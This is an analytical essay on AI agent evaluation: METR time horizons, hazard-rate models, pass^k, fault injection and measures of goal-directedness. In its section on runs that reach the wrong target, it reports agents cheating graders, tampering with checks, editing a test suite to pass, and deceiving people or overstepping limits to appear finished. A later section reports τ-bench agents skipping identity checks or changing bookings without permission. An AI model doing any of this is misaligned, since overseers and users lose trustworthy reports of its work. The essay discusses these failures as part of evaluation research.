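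In *The “Length” of “Horizons”*, Adam Scholl (2025) questions whether a time horizon measures any single thing. He suggests checking any measure of AI agency by asking whether it helps describe differences between people. He cannot see how to express the achievements of Isaac Newton or James Watt as the time horizon of their minds. Claude Shannon took about five years to discover information theory and Roald Amundsen about three to sail the Northwest Passage, but it makes little sense to call Amundsen's feat three-fifths as hard. Tasks can be difficult in many ways, and Scholl doubts that units of time can capture them all.

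He also suspects that the tasks make AI look more capable than it is. A benchmark needs problems whose solutions a program can check, and developers can most easily train AI on such problems. The judgment tasks in METR's update support this suspicion, at least in part.

One reader replied that AI minds may have different bottlenecks from human ones. Working memory limits much of human thinking, but in a species with an enormous working memory, differences in it might not matter. A measure could therefore be useless for people and useful for AI. Another reader compared horizons to scaling laws, the regular improvement of language models with size and data, which researchers rely on without a deep explanation. Both replies are fair defences of the horizon as a forecasting tool, but they do not show that it measures agency, because a trend can be regular without being a trend in agency.

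METR's human data provide a version of Scholl's check. The professionals it timed succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so by the definition METR applies to agents, they had a 50% horizon of about ninety minutes. The best agents now exceed that many times over. Yet people pursue goals that take years, such as finishing degrees, raising children and paying off mortgages. The comparison is rough, since the curve pools people of different skill who were unfamiliar with the tasks. But if horizons measured how persistently something steers toward an outcome, ninety minutes would be far too low for humans. The figure makes sense as a measure of how often capable people solve self-contained technical problems that are new to them.

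### Fewer mistakes or better recovery

A little algebra shows why an agent's time horizon doesn't determine how often it recovers from setbacks. Suppose an agent meets f faults per hour of task length, where a fault is anything that will make the task fail unless the agent deals with it, such as a tool that times out or a bug the agent introduced. Suppose also that faults are independent and that the agent recovers from each with probability r.

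A share 1 − r of the faults are fatal, so fatal faults occur at a rate of f(1 − r) per hour. This is the agent's hazard rate, its chance of failing in the next unit of task length given that it hasn't failed so far. Its chance of getting through t hours is e^(−f(1 − r)t), and setting that to one half gives

50% horizon = ln 2 / (f(1 − r)).

The horizon depends on f and r only through the product f(1 − r), so agents with very different values of f and r can have the same horizon.

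| | Faults per hour (f) | Recovery rate (r) | Hazard per hour | 50% horizon | Horizon with one extra fault per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 0.63 hours |
| Agent B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 6.9 hours | 3.5 hours |

Suppose agent A meets a fault once every ten hours on average and never recovers, while agent B meets one every hour and recovers nine times out of ten. METR's chart would show them at the same height because both have a hazard of 0.1 failures per hour, even though only B tends to get back on course after a disturbance. If an evaluator injects one extra fault per hour, A's hazard rises from 0.1 to 1.1 and its time horizon falls sharply. B's hazard rises only to 0.2 because it also recovers from nine in ten of the new faults.

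An agent's natural fault rate f and recovery rate r can be calculated from its horizons with and without injected faults. If the agent recovers from injected faults as often as from natural ones, adding m faults per hour divides the horizon by 1 + m/f. With one injected fault per hour, B's horizon halves, so its natural fault rate is one per hour, and a horizon of 6.9 hours at that rate requires a recovery rate of 0.9. A's horizon shrinks elevenfold, which gives f = 0.1 and r = 0. METR publishes only the undisturbed horizon, so its chart doesn't provide enough information to calculate both rates.

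The trend in time horizons is ambiguous in the same way, because rarer faults and better recovery would produce the same chart. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 320 minutes, and a working week is about seven and a half times as long. Under the fault-and-recovery model, an increase from one to the other would mean that f(1 − r) had fallen by the same factor. If faults stayed at one per hour, the recovery rate would have had to rise from 87% to about 98%. But recovery could also have stayed at 87% while faults became seven and a half times rarer, or both could have improved.

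Rarer faults may account for part of the growth in time horizons. METR finds that agents take fewer actions than people on the tasks they complete, because they look fewer things up and often write code in one shot. Since the horizon is measured in human time, an agent that needs fewer steps has fewer chances to go wrong per hour. Suppose an agent takes 120 steps per human hour, makes a fatal mistake on 1% of them and never recovers. Its horizon is about 35 minutes. If it learns to do the same work in 30 steps, with the same error rate per step, its horizon rises fourfold to 2.3 hours, even though it still cannot recover from mistakes.

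METR's selection of tasks gives some reason to think that agents with long horizons do recover from setbacks. METR excludes work that splits into independent pieces, so an early mistake in a long task tends to damage what comes later, and an agent that never noticed its own mistakes would need an extremely low error rate. Some obstacles also come from the task itself, and the agent cannot avoid them by being careful. If long tasks contain at least e such obstacles per hour, then f cannot be lower than e, and an agent with a horizon of h hours must have a recovery rate of at least 1 − ln 2/(eh). For a 40-hour horizon and one unavoidable obstacle every ten hours, that is 83%. If such obstacles are rare enough, as in the earlier example of a 1% chance per hour, the horizon does not imply any minimum recovery rate.

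The weak claim could be right for time horizons, because the minimum recovery rate rises with h as long as e stays the same. An evaluator could estimate e by reading the logs of successful runs and counting the obstacles that would have stopped a fixed script, but the published horizons don't come with such a count.

### Constant, falling and rising hazards

Several researchers have studied the whole curve of success rate against task length, not only its 50% point. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord of the University of Oxford proposed a simple model in which an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, with minutes measured in human working time. The success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon would be the agent's half-life.

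Under the model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of finishing a one-day task has a 25% chance of finishing a two-day task. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about 1/70 of it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had horizons of 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to the predicted 0.32 given the noise in the data.

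Ord thought this pattern suggested that tasks consist of many steps, all of which have to succeed, and that agents were "not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes". The first idea is reasonable, but the second does not follow. Agent B recovers from 90% of its faults and still has a constant hazard. A constant hazard only requires fatal faults to arrive at a steady rate, whatever share of all faults they make up.

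The contrast with people made Ord's suggestion attractive. If the hazard rate were constant, a group that succeeds half the time on tasks lasting an hour and a half would succeed about 0.4% of the time on twelve-hour tasks. (Ord's essay gives 6.25%, but that figure halves the success rate for each doubling of length instead of squaring it.) The people in METR's data succeeded more than 20% of the time at that length. Ord wondered whether people were better than AI agents at going back to fix what had failed. He also gave another possible, more mundane explanation, that the human curve mixes strong and weak performers.

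In February 2026 Ord withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve. This curve gives the chance of surviving to time t as e^(−(t/λ)^k), where λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant when k is 1, falls over time when k is below 1, and rises when k is above 1. Every model in Hamilton's analysis had a k significantly below 1. Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* gives k values clustered around 0.6 for agents and about 0.37 for people.

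The shape makes a large difference away from the 50% point, as this calculation for agents with equal horizons shows.

| Length of task | k = 1 (constant hazard) | k = 0.6 (agents) | k = 0.37 (people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the horizon | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 6% | 20% | 31% |

Ord notes that k hardly changed as models improved. The progress came from λ, which scales the hazard down at every point. One could interpret k as a measure of resilience, because an agent that becomes less likely to fail the longer it has been going may be learning from its setbacks, and people may do this better. If so, horizons lengthened with little change in resilience, which would count against the weak claim.

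But the shape of the curve can't support this interpretation, because each point on it comes from different tasks. Suppose an agent never recovers from setbacks, and its hazard of failure is constant within each task. Half of its tasks are easy, with a hazard of 0.05 per hour, and half are hard, with a hazard of 1 per hour.

- In the first hour it survives on 95% of the easy tasks and 37% of the hard ones, an average of 66%.
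- Easy tasks now make up 72% of those still going.
- In the second hour it survives on 79% of the remaining tasks.

The agent's hazard appears to fall because the hard tasks dropped out early, even though the agent did not improve between the first hour and the second. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves the footnote's claim. Any Weibull curve with a falling hazard could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard. The same is true of any METR logistic curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Zhao also shows that such curves are compatible with a hazard that rises within every task, so measuring them more accurately would not show how the hazard changes within a task. Under a standard model of varying difficulty, a fitted k of 0.6 establishes only that the true value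 within a task is 0.6 or higher.

There is good evidence that METR's tasks are such a mixture. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that if the time a task takes humans were the only thing affecting a model's chance of success, its repeated runs on a task would all succeed or all fail about 60% of the time. The actual figure is 83%. This suggests that tasks of the same length differ greatly in difficulty for any given agent, so the apparent fall in hazard is to be expected. The same reasoning applies to the gap between agents and people. METR fits a separate curve for each agent but pools its human testers, so the human curve mixes people as well as tasks and should have a lower k even if people recover no better than agents.

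Repeated runs also suggest a way to remove the effect of the mixture, since runs at the same task share whatever makes it hard. For a given task, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run would succeed with twice the accumulated hazard. The accumulated hazard doubles when the task is twice as long if the hazard is constant, and sooner if the hazard rises during the task. An analyst can therefore estimate whether the hazard rises, falls or stays constant by comparing the horizon for one success with the horizon for several in a row.

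If the hazard is constant, the horizon for four successes out of four should be a quarter of the ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's runs in which it was shorter by a factor of only 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's model, that corresponds to a k of about 1.6, meaning the hazard rises during the task. A separate team also found values of k above 1 after allowing for differences in difficulty. Hamilton found a falling hazard in the same runs, but the estimated hazard rises once the analysis accounts for how tasks differ.

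Even the corrected figure assumes that the first hour of a ten-hour task is no harder than a one-hour task, which horizon data can't confirm. Zhao tested this kind of assumption on the open model Qwen3-8B, using chains of simple arithmetic in which each answer feeds into the next. The model ran a hundred chains eight times each in two versions, one with 24 steps and one with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. It got all of the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

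Three further experiments gave the same result, and on a second model, gpt-oss-20b, the drop was 31.5 percentage points. Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B seemed to come from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, and very little from the request for more answers. These are small models doing sums without tools, so the size of the effect on METR's tasks is unknown. But an agent that does worse on the same steps when they are part of a bigger task will have a steeper curve across tasks, and an analyst could easily mistake that steeper curve for evidence of a hazard that rises within each run.

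Even if everyone agreed on which of these shapes was right, it would not show whether agents recover from setbacks. The hazard can fall for an agent that never recovers if the riskiest work, such as installing software and understanding the request, comes at the start. It can also rise for an agent that recovers from most faults, because its earlier patches make the code harder to work on.

### Runs that reach the wrong target

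Horizons also depend on what METR counts as success. An agent can satisfy a scoring program without doing the task, for example by finding the expected answer or tampering with the check. METR searches for such runs by hand and with language models and keywords. Several reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide whether to change their scores. In its progress report, METR mentions hacking and other cheating among apparently successful runs on long tasks.

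How reviewers score runs in which an agent cheats can change its measured time horizon a lot. Suppose an agent attempts 60 runs of tasks that take about 16 hours, passing 24 honestly, passing 12 by cheating and failing 24. If reviewers count the cheating runs as successes, the success rate is 60% and the horizon is longer than 16 hours. If they count them as failures, the rate is 40% and the horizon is shorter than 16 hours. If they discard them, the rate is 50% and the horizon is about 16 hours. There is a case for each choice, because nobody knows whether the agent would have solved the tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat.

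METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its deployment in June 2026 but could not give a robust time horizon for it. The old task suite had so few long tasks that, for any agent near the top of its range, a handful of disputed runs could shift the estimate by many hours. METR already regarded measurements above 16 hours as unreliable.

Rescoring can hide differences in goal-directedness. Suppose the billing agent, after five failed patches, edits the test suite so that it passes. The agent has converged on passing the tests rather than on producing correct invoices. Once reviewers correct the score, the run counts as a failure, just as it would if the agent had given up after the first patch.

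A corrected time horizon therefore measures only how well an agent converges on the target METR intended. This is sensible for measuring how much useful work an agent can do, but an agent could become steadily more determined and resourceful at passing tests while its horizon stayed level or even fell. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took egregious action to gain long-term power, so the unintended targets it observed were mostly limited to getting through the current task.

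## Repeated trials and injected faults as tests of goal pursuit

An agent may succeed because faults are rare or because it recovers from them well, and an evaluator can find out which by causing faults deliberately. Running the same task many times shows how much an agent's result depends on luck. Breaking a tool or rewording the request shows whether the agent still completes the task when its situation changes. These tests come closer to measuring convergence under perturbation than a time horizon does, though most disturb the agent less than one might expect.

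### Three formulas

Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. If an evaluator picks k of those runs at random, the chance that all k are successes is C(c, k) / C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. Averaging over tasks gives the usual estimate:

pass^k = mean of C(c, k) / C(n, k).

An agent that succeeds on eight runs out of ten has an estimated pass^3 of 56/120, or 47%, on that task. Cubing the 80% success rate would give 51%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^3 on average because the 80% is itself an estimate.

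Outcome consistency depends on each task's success rate, p:

outcome consistency = mean of (2p − 1)².

A task contributes 1 if the agent always solves it or always fails it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time. The contribution equals twice the chance that two runs of the task have the same outcome, minus 1.

Fault robustness compares the success rate with injected faults, A_f, to the success rate without them, A_0:

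fault robustness = A_f / A_0, capped at 1.

Agents with the same average success rate can differ as much as possible on pass^k and outcome consistency.

| Success rate on each task | Average | pass^8 | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on half the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 50% on every task | 50% | 0.004 | 0 |
| 0% on every task | 0% | 0 | 1 |

None of these numbers shows which agent is most goal-directed. An agent that solves the same half of the tasks on every run may be replaying solutions it learned in training. An agent that solves each task on half of its runs may be trying a sensible new approach each time but often running out of budget. An agent that always fails may be doing nothing.

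The scores also depend on how many times the evaluator runs each task. With five runs per task, an agent with a true success rate of 50% on every task would have an average consistency score of 0.2 instead of 0, because its results would often split four to one or five to zero by chance.

### Rerunning a task that nobody has changed

Almost nothing changes between identical reruns, so the sales script can have a perfect pass^k. Rabanser and colleagues removed most of the chance variation in their tests by setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, to zero on every model that allowed it. The remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and the changing load on the provider's servers.

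A low pass^k is therefore more informative than a high one. If an agent succeeds on one run and fails on the next under nearly identical conditions, small differences early in the run must be growing instead of fading. A system that converges strongly on a target should reach it despite such differences.

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) looked for the causes of such failures on OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate ordinary desktop software. An agent built on GPT-5 solved about 78% of the tasks at least once in ten runs, but only about 36% on all ten. To find out how much of this inconsistency came from random word choice, the researchers made three smaller models' outputs deterministic, so that a model shown the same inputs would always choose the same action. In a further version, each agent also wrote a plan once and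 followed it on every run. The table gives pass^3.

| Model | Normal settings | Deterministic output | Deterministic output and a fixed plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3VL-8B | 22.2% | 16.6% | 21.9% |
| OpenCUA | 12.5% | 18.0% | 18.8% |
| UI-TARS-1.5 | 15.2% | 20.5% | 16.9% |

Deterministic output helped two of the three models and hurt the third, but made none of them fully repeatable. With deterministic output, Qwen succeeded on 29.3% of single runs but solved only 16.6% of tasks in all three runs. Because the model no longer varied, the differences between runs must have started in the environment, perhaps when a window loaded late. Even reruns without deliberate changes can contain small perturbations, and these agents often failed to handle them.

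The fixed plan made an agent more like a script, although it still chose its own clicks. If the tasks had needed no adaptation, following one plan every time should have made success more repeatable. The fixed plan clearly helped only OpenCUA compared with normal settings. This suggests that the tasks reward adaptation, but the evidence is weak because an agent that writes a poor plan will repeat it on every run.

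Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues then made cosmetic changes to the desktop that were irrelevant to the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6's pass^3 fell from 61.2% to 55.7%, and GPT-5's from 45.4% to 41.6%, though only Claude's fall was statistically significant. Kimi 2.5 stayed at about 36%. The most reliable of the three models therefore also showed the clearest sensitivity to irrelevant changes.

How often agents give mixed results depends on the tasks and the scoring. On METR's software tasks, a given agent usually either succeeded on every run of a task or failed on every run. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of programming tasks in unfamiliar codebases, ran seven current models five times on each task. Of its 699 model-task pairs, only 26 earned full credit on every run and 14 earned zero on every run. But runs can earn partial credit, so an agent that completed the same 60% of a task all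 five times would fall into neither group despite being consistent.

### Fifteen models over two years

The broadest of these tests comes from Rabanser and colleagues. They compared 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, starting with Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4 Turbo and ending with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. One of their benchmarks was GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning. The other was the airline part of τ-bench. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 tasks, so Rabanser and colleagues used the remaining 26. They tested each agent under four conditions:

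- Five runs of every task as originally written.
- Five paraphrases of every task, in the style of hurried users who make typos, abbreviate and leave sentences unfinished.
- Faults in tool calls, such as timeouts, server errors and rate limits, injected with probability 0.2.
- Altered tool interfaces, in which a field called "flight_number" might become "flightNumber" and 14:00 might become 2:00 PM.

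They also asked each agent how confident it was in its answer, and used GPT-4o to look through the logs for broken rules.

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months, but overall reliability rose only slightly, with moderate improvement on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. At METR's estimated doubling time of 131 days, time horizons would have grown almost fifty-fold over the same period. Reliability and time horizons are unlikely to both measure goal-directedness when they grew at such different rates.

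The overall reliability score is a poor test of goal pursuit because more than half of it measures other things. A third of the score reflects how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and another two-ninths reflect whether the agent takes similar actions and uses similar amounts of time and money on every run. Only the three robustness metrics, which make up another third, test whether the agent still succeeds after a change, and two of those were already close to their maximum. Agents could therefore have become much better at correcting course without raising the score much.

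Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, and sometimes less so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways to solve a task, so their runs vary more. Several routes to a target help a goal-directed agent, since one may be open when another is blocked. But outcome consistency, which ignores the route, was low for every model, so many of those routes evidently didn't lead to the target.

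On τ-bench, the newest leading models broke rules less often. They were less likely to change bookings without permission, skip identity checks or let customers talk them into forbidden exceptions. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common problem. Success rates alone would have missed this improvement, because an agent can get a booking right while skipping an identity check. The improvement is some evidence that agents weren't raising their success rates by breaking rules, at least in a customer-service setting where the rules were written down. GPT-4o, which judged the logs, is much older than many of the agents.

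### The objection that reliability is only ability

Two imperfect models with the same accuracy can behave very differently. One may fail on a fixed set of tasks, which its users can learn to avoid, while the other fails on a different set each time. A perfect model would get everything right every time, so one could object that reliability reflects only ability, and that separate tests of it will become redundant as models improve. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept that this holds for a perfect model, but argue that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and that researchers keep writing harder ones.

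If an agent's average success rate is a, its outcome consistency is at least (2a − 1)². That minimum is 0.96 for an average of 99%, 0.64 for 90%, and 0 for 50%. Outcome consistency also rises when an agent fails more consistently. Some models were more consistent on the hardest GAIA questions than on easy ones, probably because they failed the hardest ones every time.

The appendix shows that reliability is more than accuracy, but it does much less to show that the additional component is goal-directedness. Fixed and scattered failures differ in how easily a user can plan around them, and error-incoherence is also based on the distinction between them. But an agent with either pattern of failure might never correct its course.

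The appendix's other example is more useful here. It describes a model that does well on a benchmark and then badly when the inputs change slightly. A fixed script behaves this way. Telling a script apart from a system that converges requires a real disturbance, which fault injection is supposed to provide.

### Retry loops

Fault robustness is the metric closest to the definition of goal-directedness, but very simple software can often handle an injected fault.

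Suppose each tool call fails with probability 0.2, independently of the others, and a script needs ten calls to finish its task. The script stops at the first error, so it finishes only 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. A programmer then adds a loop that repeats a failed call up to three times. A call now fails only if all four attempts fail, which happens with probability 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The script therefore finishes 98% of the time, and its fault robustness rises from 0.11 to 0.98.

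The same loop could be part of an agent's scaffold. Because an agent consists of a model and a scaffold, the agent as a whole would then be better at reaching its target despite disturbances. The improvement would be narrow, however, because retrying helps only with faults that go away by themselves, such as the timeout in the billing example, and not with a moved file.

In Rabanser and colleagues' test, much of the retrying happened outside the agent, in the program that injects the faults. According to their pseudocode, when the program selects a call to fail, it first makes up to three attempts to restore the call, with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent receives an error only if all three fail, which happens for 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 10.5%, of the faults. With an injection rate of 0.2, only about 2.1% of calls return a fault to the agent.

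This makes a high score easy to get. A script that gave up at the first error would still complete 81% of its ten-call tasks and 90% of its five-call tasks. Rabanser and colleagues report that fault robustness clustered near 1.0 on τ-bench and stayed high on GAIA, which they interpret as reliable recovery. The agents did better than the script did on ten-call tasks, but they weren't responsible for most of the recovery reflected in their scores.

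The rarity of visible faults may also explain why robustness showed no clear relationship with difficulty. GAIA's easiest questions take one or two steps and its hardest take six or more, so an agent should meet more faults on the hard ones. If it recovered from only some of them, faults should lower its success more on those questions. Rabanser and colleagues may be right to suggest that robustness depends more on a model's design or training than on how well it reasons about a particular task, but so few faults reached the agents that the test would have had trouble detecting a relationship with difficulty.

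*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used an injector that passes faults on to the agent. When a tool times out or reaches a rate limit, the agent receives an error message and has to decide what to do. Other faults change the data the tool returns. Gupta tested two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, over 1,280 runs of twenty tasks in scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Each model ran in two agent designs, ReAct, which alternates between reasoning and acting, and Reflexion, which adds a step where the model reflects on its failures and revises its approach.

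| Agent design | Faults met | Recovered | Extra tool calls after a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 47 | 38 (80.9%) | 1.2 |
| Reflexion | 52 | 35 (67.3%) | 1.8 |

The simpler design did better, and Gupta suggests this was because of its simpler retry logic. It needed 1.2 extra calls per fault, little more than one repetition. If these faults tested the ability to find another way to the target, an agent that stops to think about what went wrong should have had an advantage. With so few faults, a gap of this size would appear by chance about one time in eight even if the designs were equally good. The results still fit the idea that many injected faults test whether an agent tries again more than whether it tries something else.

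Retrying can raise pass^k too. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues let agents retry failed OSWorld tasks up to five times, either without targeted feedback or with a simulated user explaining how the agents' work differed from what the task required. They also tested instructions that stated the success criteria explicitly from the start. The pass^3 results follow.

| Model | Original | Explicit instructions | Plain retries | Retries with feedback |
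|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.4% | 57.6% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61.2% | 67.3% | 66.8% | 70.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 35.7% | 38.2% | 49.6% | 63.4% |

Plain retries raised Kimi's score by almost 14 percentage points without any change to the model. A retry loop needs a signal that a run has failed, and here the evaluation provided it. In Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow's terms, the negative feedback came from outside the agent. An office worker who gives the same agent a spreadsheet to fix usually has no program that can check the result against a known correct answer, so the agent would have to detect its own failure.

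### The same request in different words

Rabanser and colleagues found that agents coped worse with paraphrases than with broken tools, and that sensitivity to wording differed widely between models. Most of the leading models lost little performance on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal on GAIA. The researchers think the tasks explain the difference. An airline agent in τ-bench has only a few valid actions, so a slight misreading can't change its behavior much. A GAIA agent that reads a question slightly differently may start an entirely different web search and build every later step on it.

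A paraphrase gives the agent a different starting point, and a goal-directed system should reach the same target from many starting points. But paraphrasing also changes the words the agent uses to work out the target. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of a travel agent that fails to understand "Friday AM" and books a flight on the wrong day. That agent might have overcome many obstacles to make the booking, but it would still count as a failure because it was aiming at the wrong flight. A low score for prompt robustness doesn't distinguish this from failing to pursue the right target effectively.

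The OSWorld results suggest that mistaken targets are common. Explicit instructions raised GPT-5's pass^3 from 45.4% to 57.6%, slightly more than plain retries did. The researchers used the scoring programs to help write these instructions, while trying not to make the tasks trivial. The original requests often had several reasonable readings, only some of which led to a passing score. An agent could therefore competently pursue a different outcome in each run, and its pass^k would be low even though each run might look quite goal-directed on its own.

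Gupta also found that rewording requests lowered success rates. Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded on 96.9% of runs with the original requests, but on 88.1% after Gupta swapped in synonyms, reordered the constraints, and added irrelevant details and corrections. GPT-4o's success rate fell to almost the same level. *ReliabilityBench* combines repeated runs, altered requests and injected faults in what Gupta calls a reliability surface, which gives the chance that all k runs succeed at each level of rewording and of faults. This is a better design for studying convergence than varying one of them alone, since real agents face vague requests and broken tools together. However, Gupta ran each combination only twice, and twenty tasks are too few to map such a surface in detail.

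Models can fail even very easy questions because of wording or layout. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variants. The variants change the wording, the objects or the layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026). A model gets credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly across repeated attempts.

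The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try, but under the stricter rule they passed an average of only 85.8% of families, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between the share of families a model could solve and the share it solved consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

Part of the fall among the best models comes from requiring several correct answers. A model with a 97% chance of answering each of four prompts correctly has an 89% chance of getting all four right, even if each is asked only once. The questions are also harder for AI than they look, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. The results therefore show that advanced models still have gaps in basic skills, but they don't provide an error rate for everyday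 questions.

We can learn very little about goal-directedness from tests that use single questions and answers. Kelly and colleagues chose this format so that the results would reflect the model and not its tools or scaffold. But a model that gives only one answer has no later action to change, so its score could rise to 100% without any improvement in what it does after a setback.

However, the errors do point to a limit on correction. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, although only 316 of the 544 prompts (58%) included an image, according to *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026). Extra reasoning helped much less with these errors than with text. Similarly, a thermostat can't correct a temperature that its thermometer misreads. An agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen may likewise carry on from a mistake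 it hasn't seen.

### The metrics and the four parts of the definition

The metrics cover the four parts of convergence under perturbation unevenly.

| Metric | Must the agent reach the target? | Varied starting points | Perturbations | Changes of action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pass^k | Yes | None | Chance differences only | Not scored |
| Outcome consistency | No | None | Chance differences only | Not scored |
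| Consistency of action sequences | No | None | Chance differences only | Lower the score |
| Prompt robustness | Yes | Wording of the request | None during the task | Not scored |
| Environment robustness | Yes | Names and formats | None during the task | Not scored |
| Fault robustness | Yes | None | Tool failures, many of them brief | Not scored |
| Recovery rate | Yes | None | Whatever errors or faults occur | Not scored |
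| Families in *Humanity's First Exam* | Yes | Variants of a question | None | No actions to change |

Rabanser and colleagues' test of environment robustness belongs with the tests of starting points because they gave the agent the altered names at the start, in its tool descriptions. The change would have broken a script written for the old names, but an agent that reads the descriptions before acting would encounter nothing unexpected. Renaming a field halfway through the task would have been a harder test.

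A test of convergence should score only the final result, because convergence allows any route. Gupta counts two runs as equally successful if they leave the same booking in the system, whatever the agent did on the way. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades the records an agent leaves behind instead of what the agent says about them, and repeats the test twenty times.

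The metric that does examine actions gives higher scores to agents whose runs are more alike. Rabanser and colleagues compare how often each type of action occurs in different runs, and count how many edits would turn one run's list of actions into another's. A script that repeats the same actions in the same order would get the maximum score of 1 on both measures. Suppose the billing agent reads the bug report, runs the tests, searches for the file, edits it and runs the tests again. On another run it runs the tests before reading the report, then continues as before. The action types occur equally often, so their consistency is 1. But turning one list into the other takes two edits out of five actions, so the consistency of the order is 0.6.

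Agents were much more consistent in the types of action they used than in the order. Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, the research team's results site, infers that reliability requires more stable planning and execution. That makes sense for a bank that has to audit what its agents do. But variation is often evidence of goal-directedness, since a system that reaches the same end by different means as circumstances change is doing what the definition requires. Rabanser and colleagues accept in their appendix that an agent with several ways of working may cope better with unexpected obstacles, and they let users drop this metric from the total.

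Varied actions are evidence of goal-directedness only when the variation follows a disturbance and helps the agent get around it. If an agent reads the report first on Monday and runs the tests first on Tuesday when nothing in the situation has changed, it isn't responding to anything. Its actions might vary simply because the model is noisy.

Lassiter and Bent (2026) don't classify these metrics as tests of goal pursuit either. *Defining AI Agents* sorts existing evaluations under five aspects of being an agent. It puts consistency and robustness under interaction with the environment, and treats goal-directed behaviour (the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives) as a separate aspect. A classification can't settle what a metric measures, but this one shows that the strong claim isn't simply how the field already understands reliability.

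Evaluators could get closer to measuring goal-directedness with the kind of data they already collect. They would need a fault that the agent can't fix by repeating the same action, such as a file that moves halfway through the task. The injector and scaffold also must not repair the fault for the agent. Evaluators could then compare runs with and without the fault, looking at the result and the actions together.

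| | Actions change after the fault | Actions stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent reaches the target** | The agent probably corrected its course | The fault did no harm, or something else repaired it |
| **Agent misses the target** | The agent may have tried and failed, or lost its way | The agent behaved like a script |

Fault robustness is the total of the top row, regardless of column, so it counts runs in which the fault was harmless as successes, along with runs in which the agent made a real correction. The bottom-left cell is the hardest to interpret because it includes agents that lack the skill to finish, like the one with the five bad patches.

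## Experiments that separate goal pursuit from ability

The agent with the five bad patches failed to fix the billing bug because it lacked the ability. Suppose another agent understands the tax rules but fails because it submits its first guess without checking it. Time horizons and pass^k count both runs as failures, so they can't show whether an agent lacked ability or didn't use it.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Tom Everitt and colleagues define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. This ability-adjusted goal-directedness differs from convergence under perturbation because an agent can do its best and still never reach the target. To measure it, an evaluator needs to know how well the agent would do if it used its abilities fully.

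### Predicting a score from subtasks

Everitt and colleagues compare the model's average score on a task with two others, the average score from choosing actions at random and the score they predict for a model that makes full use of its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual − random) / (full use − random).

A result of 1 means that the model fully used its abilities, and 0 means that it did no better than chance. A result above 1 would mean that the researchers had underestimated its abilities.

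One task is to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A random pair averages 15 cm and the best pair averages 17 cm. An agent might measure blocks well enough to average 16.8 cm but build towers that average only 16.2 cm. It gains 1.2 cm over a random pair when its skill would allow 1.8 cm, so its goal-directedness is 1.2/1.8, or 0.67. A less skilled agent that could average at most 16.2 cm would score 1 for building equally tall towers.

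The agent can measure each block any number of times, but every reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. To find out how well a model can measure, the researchers ask it only to estimate the height of a single block, and they record its errors. A simulation then adds errors drawn from this record to the true heights of a set of blocks, picks the two with the greatest estimated heights, and adds up their true heights. The average total over 10,000 repetitions is the height of the tower that a model with this measuring ability should build.

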